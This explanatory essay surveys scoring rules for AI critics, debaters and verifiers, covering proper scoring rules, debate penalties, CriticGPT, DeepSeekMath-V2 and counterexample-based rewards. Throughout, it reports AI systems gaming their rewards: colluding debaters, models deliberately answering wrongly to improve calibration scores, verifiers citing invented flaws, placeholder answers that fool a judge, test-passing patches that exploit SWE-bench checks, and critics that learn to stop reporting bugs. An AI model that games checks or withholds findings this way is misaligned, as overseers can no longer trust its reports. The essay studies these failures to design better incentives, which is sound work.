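Suppose opponents overturn 20% of true arguments and 70% of lies. Any penalty δ between about 0.43 and 4, including Demski's value of 1, then deters liars without deterring honest debaters. If opponents overturn 60% of true arguments and 80% of lies, δ has to be between 0.25 and 0.67, and a penalty of 2 points would deter honest debaters as well as liars. If truth and lies are equally easy to overturn, no penalty can deter only the liars.

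Shah objected that, under the proposal, the second debater may concede to a lie because it could lose 2 points if it objects honestly and the first debater lies again. Shah also pointed out that no score based on the judge's reactions can favour honesty in the worst case, where every argument, true or false, has a convincing reply. Demski accepted much of this and added a note to the post conceding that the post doesn't offer much of an argument for abandoning zero-sum scores. Demski still thought that false replies might be harder for debaters to discover during training, even if they always exist.

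The post also discusses Vojtech Kovařík's objection that debate needs zero-sum rewards. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise its chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if confusion means a draw, but may keep quiet if confusion means both debaters lose. Kovařík's broader worry was that almost any departure from zero-sum rewards gives debaters some reason to go easy on each other.

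Demski's rule is vulnerable to collusion. Each successful refutation takes a point from the pair's combined score, so two colluding debaters would do best by never criticising each other. In the three-role scheme, each refutation adds to the combined score, so colluding agents would instead produce as many refutations as possible.

Another commenter raised the collusion problem, and Demski replied that the commenter was treating training too much like a negotiation between people. If training adjusts each debater only to raise its own immediate score, neither learns to sacrifice points for the other's benefit. This is a fair answer for simple training methods, but, as Demski acknowledged, a model might still develop goals that lead it to collude. The answer also doesn't address collusion between two accounts controlled by the same person.

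Verified findings would make point-by-point scoring much more practical. If a test shows that an objection is correct, a clever reply can't take the points away, so f falls to the rate at which the test wrongly rejects true claims. The penalty can then be high enough to deter most lies without discouraging honest debaters. Shah's worst case still applies to questions that nobody can test.

### Training a detector against a source of errors

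A process reward model grades each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained two models with scores that don't sum to a constant. The generator takes a correct step from a mathematics solution and tries to turn it into a wrong one that looks right. The detector classifies steps as correct or incorrect. An automatic check compares the altered step with a reference solution to decide which model was right.

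| Altered step | Detector's verdict | Generator's score | Detector's score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 | −2 |

A zero-sum version would give the generator the negative of the detector's score. The generator would then earn a point for leaving a step correct but making it look suspicious, which isn't its job. Under the scores in the table, the generator always does better to make a mistake, even one the detector catches, than to leave the step correct.

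The drawback is that the combined score is highest when the generator makes a mistake and the detector spots it. Colluding models would settle on blatant errors, much like the finder and challenger producing junk. Juneja and colleagues trained each model on its own score, updating one while freezing the other, so the generator was not rewarded for helping the detector. In one problem about rolling dice, the generator's mistakes became subtler. Early in training it miscounted the odd faces, and later it took a plain average of probabilities where the problem needed a weighted one.

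The detector gets the same ±1 score as the judge in *Agentic Debate*. A judge could do well by calling all of Ben's claims wrong without checking them, but the detector couldn't do the same because half of its training examples were original, correct steps.

To test the detector, Juneja and colleagues used it to guide four other models through five sets of mathematics problems. They report that it raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest rival method of training a process reward model, and by 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of problems unlike the training data. Their published scores don't support these figures. The unweighted average gains are about 2.3 points overall and 3.1 on JEEBench. None of the four models gained more than 4.7 points on JEEBench, so the average there can't be 5.3. On MATH500, the test closest to the training data, the detector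 never beat ReST-MCTS and was sometimes slightly worse.

The results were better when the team used the detector's grades as a reward for training another model, Gemma-3-12B.

| Source of the reward | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.8% | 43.2% |
| Correct final answer | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| ReST-MCTS | 83.0% | 51.6% |
| New detector | 86.8% | 58.6% |

It's hard to say how much the scoring rule contributed. When the team removed two features meant to stabilise training, average accuracy in one test fell from 85.2% to 78.4%, but the scoring rule stayed the same. The automatic check is also rather crude. It compares wording, names, numbers and the order of operations, so it could mistake an unusual but correct step for an error. The generator would then earn a point whenever the detector correctly accepted that step.

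The detector also repeatedly accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as one that used the alternating series test on a series whose terms didn't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the detector got little practice at catching this kind of mistake because the generator rarely produced it. They also found that a larger generator improved results more than a larger detector did.

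## Should participants state how confident they are?

Under a fixed reward and penalty, a finder who is 35% sure of a claim and one who is 95% sure submit the same report. A reviewer with time to check only one would want to know which finder is more confident. The organiser could ask finders to state their confidence, but finders would need a reason to answer honestly.

The most obvious scoring rule gives participants no incentive to state their confidence honestly. Suppose a finder who states confidence q gains q points if the check upholds her claim and loses q points if it doesn't. If she thinks the check is 60% likely to uphold it, she expects to gain 0.6q − 0.4q = 0.2q points, so she does best to state 100% confidence. The same is true for anyone who is more than 50% sure.

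### Proper scoring rules

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters could also be tempted to play the scoring system, since analysing the score is often easier than analysing the weather. He proposed squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. He added the squares for rain and no rain, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions and the forecasts scored 0.19. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

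*Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2007) reviews the general theory of scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if nobody can raise their expected score by stating a probability they don't believe. It is strictly proper if doing so always lowers their expected score.

To build a strictly proper rule, the organiser first decides how much an honest person should expect to earn at each probability p, and draws this as a curve G(p) that bends upwards. Somebody who states q then receives

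G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) if the event happens, and G(q) − qG′(q) if it doesn't,

where G′ is the slope of the curve. This payment is a bet whose average value, plotted against the true probability, is the straight line that touches the curve at q. The line lies below the curve everywhere else, so a person who believes p can do no better than to choose the line that touches at p.

### A rule for claims that finders choose

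Brier's forecasters had to forecast the weather on each occasion, but finders choose which claims to make and how many. An organiser could adapt Brier's score so that it never falls below zero, awarding 1 − (1 − q)² points for a true claim and 1 − q² for a false one, where q is the finder's stated confidence that the claim is true. This rule is strictly proper, but a finder can still earn a full point for every false claim it invents by honestly stating 0% confidence in it.

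Averaging the scores doesn't help much because, as Gneiting and Raftery point out, scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of cases. A finder who reports a few obvious flaws at 99% confidence will have an excellent average even if they missed every difficult one.

A better rule gives zero for silence and makes weak claims lose points on average. Let a set the size of the reward, and let b be a charge on every claim. For stated confidence q, the finder receives

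a[1 − (1 − q)²] − b if the check upholds the finding, and

−aq² − b if the check rejects it.

If the true probability is p, her expected score is

pa(2q − q²) − (1 − p)aq² − b = a(2pq − q²) − b = ap² − a(p − q)² − b.

Only the middle term of the last expression depends on what she states, and it is smallest when q = p. Honesty therefore gives her the highest expected score, which is ap² − b. She gains from reporting only when this is positive, so p must exceed √(b/a). With a = 10 and b = 0.9, the threshold is √0.09, or 30%.

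| Stated confidence | Points if upheld | Points if rejected | Average if honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| 30% | 4.2 | −1.8 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 6.6 | −3.4 | 1.6 |
| 70% | 8.2 | −5.8 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 9.0 | −9.0 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 9.1 | −10.9 | 9.1 |

A finder who is 60% sure of a claim but reports 90% expects to score 1.8 points, instead of the 2.7 she would expect if she reported 60%. If she is only 20% sure, her expected score is at most −0.5 whatever she reports, so exaggerating can't give a weak claim a positive expected score. Misstating her confidence by ten percentage points lowers her expected score by only 0.1, so she has little reason to spend long deciding between 60% and 70%.

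The charge b applies to every claim, but setting it equal to the cost of review would discourage some claims that are worth checking. Suppose a true finding is worth 10 points to the organiser and each check costs 0.9. Checking is then worthwhile for any claim with more than a 9% chance of being true, but finders don't submit claims below 30%. A 20% claim is worth an average of 2 points to the organiser before the cost of checking, but only 0.4 to the finder before the charge. Every strictly proper rule with the same payments at 0% and 100% leaves some gap, because the curve of the finder's average payment must lie below the straight line between those two points. To receive claims down to 9%, the organiser would have to lower b to 0.081 and pay most of the cost of reviewing itself.

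If a is the severity weight and b stays at 0.9, the threshold is 30% for a ten-point flaw, 55% for a three-point flaw and 95% for a one-point flaw. As with a fixed penalty, making b proportional to the weight gives every flaw the same threshold.

### What a fixed penalty leaves out

A reward of 10 and a penalty of about 4.3 also give a threshold of 30%, but a submission then shows only that the finder's confidence is above it. If finders state probabilities, the organiser can check the most likely claims first, and a client with fewer reviewers can apply a stricter cutoff to the same reports. The organiser can also check whether a finder is well calibrated, for example whether about 70% of the claims she rates at 70% turn out to be true. Brier made this comparison for 85 rain forecasts and found that the forecasters needed to adjust their scale.

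The main disadvantage is the larger penalty for confident mistakes. A finder who says 90% and is wrong loses 9 points, about twice the fixed penalty. The guarantee of honesty holds only if a finder cares solely about her average score, so one who dislikes large losses may understate her confidence.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) advocate fixed penalties in AI testing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they argue that language models keep making things up partly because most tests reward guessing. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

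Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% (misprinted as 2 in the paper) and 9 for 90%. This is the usual formula for a fixed penalty, but they stress announcing the target. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model does well under some penalties and a bold one under others. A model that is told the target can adjust to it, so one model can be best at every target.

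Getting a model to adjust to a confidence target may be harder than announcing the target. Wu and colleagues tried to train this behaviour and reported that their method did not make models act differently at different targets, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which proposes its own training method.

The quadratic rule combines many such tests. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that adding up the announced-penalty scores over a range of targets produces a proper scoring rule. A finder who says 70% in effect agrees to answer at every target below 70% and to stay silent at every target above it. If each target t has weight 2(1 − t), a finder who states confidence q scores a total of 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one,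 which is the worked rule with a = 1 and b = 0.

### Training models with calibration rewards

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small, openly available model. The model reasoned about a question, gave an answer, analysed its uncertainty and stated how confident it was. In one experiment, it trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The team had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure.

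To measure calibration error, the team grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The last two columns are averages over six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
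| The same, plus a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy barely changed. The reward mattered more than the extra reasoning. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the calibration-trained model's error was only 0.09 without that analysis.

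On unfamiliar questions, however, the model's stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. An organiser who moves a calibrated auditor to a new kind of code should expect similar errors. The model also had to answer every question and couldn't collect points by inventing more questions, so b = 0 was harmless here. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn to withhold weak claims.

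A model can also improve its calibration score by answering wrongly on purpose. If its only reward is the negative squared error of its stated confidence, a model that is 60% sure of its best answer and says so will score −0.24 on average. If it instead gives an answer that is certainly false and states 0% confidence, it scores 0, the maximum. Adding a point for a correct answer removes this incentive unless the calibration penalty is too large. If the penalty is doubled, a model that is less than 50% sure still scores better by answering wrongly on purpose.

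Tan and colleagues found that models can learn this trick on practical datasets, sabotaging only some of their answers, and that rules designed to prevent it succeed. Damani's rule is one of the safe ones, and *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of accuracy and squared error. The worked rule for findings is also safe, because a finder who submits a claim she knows is false, with 0% confidence, loses b.

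### Prover-estimator debate

Stated probabilities may also help with obfuscated arguments, whose errors an honest opponent can't locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the opponent find the error. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator only says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.

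Her payoff is

direction × (outcome − Bob's probability),

where the direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right", and the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. Bob's payoff is the negative of hers. Suppose Bob says 80% and Alice says that this is too high. She gains 0.8 if the subclaim is false and loses 0.2 if it is true. If it really has an 80% chance of being true, she expects nothing. If it has a 50% chance, she expects 0.3. No single payment here is a proper scoring rule, but Bob has a reason to be accurate because Alice can choose the direction of the bet.

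A person judges the outcome only in the last round. In earlier rounds, Alice breaks each chosen subclaim down further, and the protocol draws the outcome at random from Bob's probabilities for the smaller pieces. These rounds test whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. The stakes grow from round to round, so a dishonest Bob eventually loses more than he gained earlier.

Suppose Alice claims that an enormous number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor might take too long. In an ordinary debate, he would have to guess which range contains one. Here he can say that Alice's claim is almost certainly false, and that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't profitably bet against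 any of his numbers. She also earns little for her original answer, because that part of her reward depends on Bob's initial estimate agreeing with her.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the idea to code review. A reviewer who distrusts a piece of code but can't find the bug can give it a low probability of working, and the programmer then has a reason to supply tests. This makes a suspicion somewhat useful even when it is too vague to count as a finding, though the client still doesn't learn what to fix.

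The protocol sometimes rejects good arguments because it requires them to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If a proof has ten essential steps and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be wrong as much as half the time. But if two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, a 5% chance of error in each study could overturn the majority at most 20% of the time. A prover with only an unstable argument loses even when she is right, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer mistake.

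These results are theoretical, without experiments. A July 2026 revision corrected the main theorem, which had defined stability incorrectly. Training could also be slow, because the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

### Prizes, rankings and unreliable checks

Under the rule in the worked example, participants can expect to earn the most by stating their true confidence, provided each point is worth the same amount of money. That condition fails when participants are rewarded by rank. Suppose Ana is 8.5 points behind the leader and has one claim left, which she thinks is 50% likely to be true. If she states 50%, she can gain at most 6.6 points and is certain to lose. If she states 80%, a true claim earns 8.7 points, so by her estimate she has an even chance of winning.

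Dividing a fixed prize in proportion to points also distorts the confidence that participants state. Suppose two finders share $10,000, and the organiser counts a negative total as zero. A finder with no points faces a rival with 5, and has one claim that she thinks is 50% likely to be true. Stating 50% earns her $2,845 on average, while claiming to be certain earns her $3,227, because her total can't fall below zero. A finder who already has 20 points gains by understating her confidence. Stating 40% instead of 50% protects her lead and raises her average slightly, from about $8,051 to $8,069. The organiser can avoid both problems by paying a fixed price per point and collecting what finders with negative totals owe, perhaps from a deposit, but then can't know the total bill in advance.

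Splitting credit for duplicate findings also distorts stated confidence. If a finder expects to split her gains with two others but bear her losses alone, she does best to state 33% when she is 60% sure. It is safer to give each finder her full confidence score and split only a separate bonus for true findings. The bonus doesn't depend on stated confidence, so finders still do best to state their true confidence, although it lowers the confidence at which reporting is worthwhile.

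When the check is unreliable, finders score highest on average by stating the chance that it will accept the claim, which may differ from the chance that the claim is true. Suppose the check accepts 30% of false claims and rejects 10% of true ones. A finder who is 90% sure should say 84%, and one who has invented her claim should say 30%. With a = 10 and b = 0.9, the inventor breaks even on average, and she would gain if the check accepted slightly more false claims.

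To deter invented findings, b must exceed a times the square of the false-acceptance rate. For the language models that accepted more than three-quarters of the invalid feedback on students' programs, b would have to be above 5.6. A charge that high would stop anyone less than 75% sure from reporting a finding, even if the check were perfectly reliable. The organiser should also hide the stated confidence from the judge, or finders may raise it to make their claims more persuasive.

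## What happens when AI critics are trained or prompted with such scores?

Developers can use a score for an AI critic in three ways. They can train the model with the score as a reward, use it as a filter to pick the best of several outputs without changing the model, or describe the point system in a prompt without calculating a score. The evidence for training and filtering is much better than the evidence for prompting.

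### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

OpenAI combined training and filtering for CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model that comments on code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and explained each one in writing. They also tried to make sure that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A separate reward model learned to predict these rankings, and its predictions became CriticGPT's reward.

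This reward predicted a person's overall opinion of a critique and did not assign a fixed number of points to each true or false claim. But the inserted bug gave the contractors something definite to look for. They agreed less about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on rankings of those critiques did far worse, even at finding naturally occurring bugs. This result is more encouraging than older evidence, in which bug detectors trained on artificial bugs failed on real software.

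On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each review. However, it invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than they did.

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain false or trivial claims. A critic can therefore raise its recall by padding its critiques with extra claims. Training alone, by contrast, made CriticGPT's claims more precise, but on natural bugs it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT, partly because it had less training overall.

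The team used a search to adjust this balance without retraining the model. The search forces the critic to start a new comment by quoting a piece of the code, samples four continuations, keeps the best two and repeats. From 28 candidate critiques, it picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + L × number of comments.

L is a bonus for each comment, right or wrong. If one more comment lowers the reward model's score by 0.3, the search picks the longer critique when L is 0.4 and the shorter one when L is 0.2. Critiques averaged two to five comments across the settings the team tried. With higher values of L, they identified more of the real problems but also included more spurious ones.

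McAleese and colleagues didn't know which value of L would be most useful for training. An organiser can work this out after deciding how harmful a false claim is relative to the value of a caught bug. If raising L would lead the critic to catch ten more bugs and make forty more false claims, the higher value is better when catching a bug does more than four times as much good as a false claim does harm.

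People can also do some of the filtering. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted or edited the bad ones, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer invented bugs.

### Checking the reasons behind a grade

A critic can reach the right verdict for a made-up reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, dealt with this problem while training a model to assess mathematical proofs at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Experts graded proofs written by an AI model, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The model in training, called the verifier, had to list a proof's problems and predict its grade. If the expert's grade was s and the verifier's was s′, the reward was

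1 − |s′ − s|,

as long as the response was in the required format.

This reward didn't depend on the list of problems. A verifier could correctly score a proof 0.5, list a sound step as a problem and still earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues call this a critical vulnerability, though they don't report how often the verifier exploited it.

They added a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems existed and justified the grade. Experts marked a set of the verifier's analyses on these points, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their marks. The team multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The table shows possible results for a proof whose true grade is 0.5, with plausible marks for each analysis.

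| Verifier's analysis | Original reward | Meta-verifier's mark | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 0.5, real minor gap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grade 0.5, invented problem | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grade 0, real minor gap called fatal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With the new reward, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades were as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the quality score, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier scores highly.

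The new reward also does little to improve recall. One fatal error is enough to justify a grade of 0, so the reward gives a verifier no incentive to look for a second.

Shao and colleagues then used the two models to grade new proofs. They sampled several analyses of each proof and ran the meta-verifier several times on each analysis that reported a problem. An analysis counted as valid if most of these checks confirmed it. A proof received the lowest grade that any analysis gave it if enough of the analyses giving that grade were valid, and it received a 1 if no reported problem was confirmed. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This process replaced human grading in the last two rounds of training. It relies on the fact that checking a reported problem is easier than finding one, which is also the main appeal of scoring by verified findings.

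The team also rewarded the proof-writing model for reporting its own mistakes. The model had tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The new reward gave 76% of the weight to the proof's grade and 24% to the model's assessment of its own work. With a worthless proof, the model earns 0.24 for explaining accurately what is wrong and nothing for calling the proof perfect. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1, so fixing a flaw still earns much more than reporting it.

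For the hardest problems, the system used the verifier's grades to select proofs. It started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then repeatedly revised the most promising proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it had done 16 rounds. Mathematicians who marked the final proofs gave the system 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

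### Rewarding a working counterexample

A critic can prove that a computer program is wrong by giving an input on which it fails. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic called Arbiter to find such inputs for programming-contest problems. Arbiter reads the problem and one submitted program, but can't see the official tests or a correct solution. It runs its own tests, then accepts or rejects the program. If it rejects the program, it also describes the suspected fault and writes a short script that generates a failing input.

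Deng and colleagues first based the model's reward only on its verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could do well by leaning towards rejection without testing anything. Its reward rose, but its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to less than one. They then made most of the reward for rejecting a program depend on the counterexample.

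| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correctly rejects the program | 0.05 |
| Script runs | 0.05 |
| Script produces an input the problem allows | 0.10 |
| Input makes the program fail | 0.75 |
| Names the right type of failure | 0.05 |
| Correctly accepts the program | 1.00 |

The critic earned an extra 0.10 for a counterexample to a program that had passed the official tests. Unlike EVMBench's scoring, this reward gives the critic a reason to look for mistakes the organiser missed.

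The next table compares three versions of the same 35-billion-parameter model. The first results column covers faulty programs from two benchmarks, and the second covers the benchmark that also includes correct programs.

| Version | Faulty programs broken | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 16.1% | 65.1% |
| With tools | 40.6% | 71.4% |
| With tools, after training | 62.7% | 87.4% |

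Training helped a great deal, although Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger general model, broke 75.7% of the faulty programs without any tools. The results also show that a critic can correctly reject a faulty program without breaking it. On a benchmark of only faulty programs, the version without tools rejected about 87% but broke fewer than one in five.

Deng and colleagues also tried deducting 0.5 points whenever the critic accepted a faulty program. Without this penalty, a critic that can produce an allowed input but not one that breaks the program earns c on average by accepting, where c is the probability that the program is correct. It earns 0.2(1 − c) on average by rejecting, assuming that a wrong rejection earns nothing. It should therefore accept whenever c is above 1/6 (about 17%), even if it thinks the program is 80% likely to be faulty. With the penalty, it should accept only when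 c is above about 41%.

On the harder part of the benchmark, the penalty raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 77.8% to 81.0%, as expected. But the critic also accepted fewer of the correct programs, 62.9% instead of 76.7%. With 210 correct programs in that part, this works out to 15 fewer faulty programs accepted and 29 more correct ones rejected. The penalty is worthwhile only if accepting a faulty program is at least about twice as bad as rejecting a correct one. The team left it out of the final version.

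*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also bases the critic's reward on running code, but it measures how well a fixed model corrects its code after reading the critique. The paper reports relative improvements of up to 106.1% on coding benchmarks from repeated criticism and revision. This reward teaches the critic to help an author revise, which isn't quite the same as finding flaws. The critic may earn nothing for a real flaw that the author can't fix, and it could earn points for a mistaken objection that happens to prompt a better rewrite.

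*ATGen* (2025) trains a model to write tests and rewards it when a faulty program fails one. A program can also fail because the test's expected answer is wrong, so the model is also trained to give correct expected answers. Another model keeps supplying harder bugs that the current tests miss. *ExecuCritic* (2026) similarly trains its critic on the changing output of a model that writes code, and uses hidden tests to decide which programs are correct. Both methods try to keep the critic from specialising in old mistakes.

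Learning to judge code can also help a model write it, but it doesn't replace practice at writing code. *Critique-Coder* (2025) rewarded a model for correct verdicts on solutions as part of its training. The model scored 59.0 on a coding benchmark, 2.4 points more than with ordinary reinforcement learning alone. Training only on critiques gave worse results than ordinary reinforcement learning.

### When a critic stops reporting bugs

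Tests can miss flaws, so scoring a critic by them will sometimes reward it for calling a faulty program correct. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied when these mistaken rewards teach a model to stop reporting bugs.

One AI critic reads a short Python function and answers either "correct", which always earns a reward of b, or "buggy" with a counterexample, which earns r if the counterexample works and nothing otherwise. If its counterexamples for faulty functions work with probability p, reporting a bug in one earns pr on average. Training should therefore favour reporting bugs when pr is greater than b.

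This is the same reporting threshold in another form. Awarding b points for reporting nothing gives a critic the same incentives as awarding 0 for reporting nothing, r − b for a successful claim and −b for a failed one. A large reward for reporting no problems can therefore deter a critic from making claims, just as a heavy penalty for false claims can.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction on two small code models, arithmetic problems that a model could decline to answer, and a logic task with much the same structure. No model had largely given up on the honest answer by the end of a run with pr/b above 1. One of the code models started with p = 0.735, so if "correct" earned 1 point, a working counterexample had to earn more than about 1.36 points to put pr/b above 1.

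Slightly below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model could increase its reward by improving. The researchers compared a real check with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the same average rate as the check at the start of training. In the logic task with pr/b at 0.95, all four models trained with the check recovered after an early fall and gave the honest answer in 68–85% of relevant cases, while all four trained with the lottery almost entirely stopped giving it. With the real check, better work raised the chance of a reward, which could outweigh slightly unfavourable reward terms.

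This suggests starting with a generous reward for verified findings and reducing it once the critic has improved. In a harder version of the logic task, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92. Models trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and none was above 47% after 160 training steps.

Very high rewards caused the opposite problem, with the models calling too many correct programs buggy. When pr/b was 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct programs. The expected-score formula doesn't predict this, because no counterexample to a correct program can work, so calling it buggy earns nothing, while calling it correct always earns b. But each training step on a faulty program also made the model more likely to say "buggy" about other programs. At a ratio of 2, the models recognised correct programs about as often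 as before training.

An organiser who trains a critic should therefore test it on sound work as well as flawed work, even if the reward doesn't seem to encourage false alarms. These models were small (3 to 4 billion parameters in the coding experiments), so the safe range may differ for larger ones.

A critic that doesn't report a flaw may still detect it internally. In the logic task, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to one model's internal activations before training. The classifier could still recover the truth after the model had stopped giving honest answers.

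### Learning the checker's blind spots

In *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026), a model in training had to propose a research idea in answer to a question, and a judge decided whether the idea matched the one in a published paper. The model sometimes fooled the judge by writing only a placeholder, such as "... the answer part ...". The judge had the paper's abstract, so it filled in the missing idea itself, found that this matched the abstract, and awarded the point.

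Salimi and colleagues responded by prioritizing precision, the share of accepted ideas that deserved a reward, over recall. They argue that failing to reward a good idea does less harm in training than rewarding a bad one, because the model will repeat whatever trick earned it the reward. In their final judge, two AI analysts compare the idea with the abstract and challenge each other's conclusions, and then an evaluator decides. The team compared this judge with others on 177 examples labelled by seven experts.

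| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of word meanings | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Single AI model | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The perfect precision is less impressive than it looks, because the published figures imply that the final judge accepted only about 17 ideas per run. A judge whose accepted ideas were bad 10% of the time would still get 17 out of 17 right in about one run in six. The team also tried more than fifty prompting strategies on the same examples, so the winning strategy may have scored well partly because it happened to suit those examples.

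The argument for putting precision first is strongest when a learner can find a mistake in the judging and exploit it repeatedly. The single model accepted 49% of the good ideas and about 4% of the bad ones, which gives a J of 0.45, while the final judge's J is 0.30. In the model of Rad and colleagues, a learner should therefore improve faster with the single model as its judge. But their model assumes a fixed error rate, and a trick like the placeholder can raise that rate as training goes on.

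Salimi and colleagues were training a model to propose ideas, so applying their lesson to critics needs some care. A judge this strict rejects 70% of good submissions. If it ruled on findings, and each accepted claim earned one point while each rejected claim lost one, a finder who was certain a flaw was real would still expect 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points for reporting it. Such a judge should award points but not deduct them.

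Checks that run code have blind spots too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems with automatic tests. When looking for loopholes, Claude Sonnet 4 found patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference solution in 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 57.8%. A check that seems sound against today's participants may therefore fail against stronger ones.

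*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) shows in controlled tasks that optimisation can teach a model to exploit bugs in a checker and earn high rewards for wrong answers. It recommends testing the checker with many unusual submissions before training starts and comparing strict and lenient versions of it.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* showed that models don't always learn to use such loopholes. One comparison trained two copies of a small model on the same 250 tasks, changing only the tests that supplied the reward. The same wrong program would pass the faulty tests every time, so the model could have learned to rely on it. Small models may rarely stumble on such programs, whereas the auditing study used capable models that were looking for them.

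### Do points in a prompt matter?

*Adversarial Bug Hunt*, an adaptation of the three-role scheme, describes its points as a prompt technique that biases agents through sycophancy, their tendency to give people what they seem to want. It reports no measurements, so it can't show whether the points have any effect that plain instructions wouldn't.

Telling a model that "a wrong dispute costs double" may make it more careful even if nobody computes the score, because its training data includes many games and exams. But the model could also respond to the general tone and ignore the numbers. Wu and colleagues failed to train models to follow stated confidence targets, which suggests that this kind of arithmetic is hard for models.

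The effect of the point values on the agents would be fairly simple to test. An experimenter could give the same three agents the same code with seeded flaws, once with no points, once with the original points, and once with the loss for a wrongful dispute raised from two to ten times the bug's value. A challenger that maximizes its expected score should become much more cautious when the loss rises, because the confidence it needs to dispute a bug goes from 67% to 91%. If its disputes change when points are introduced but not when the loss rises, then being scored at all affects it more than the size of the penalty.

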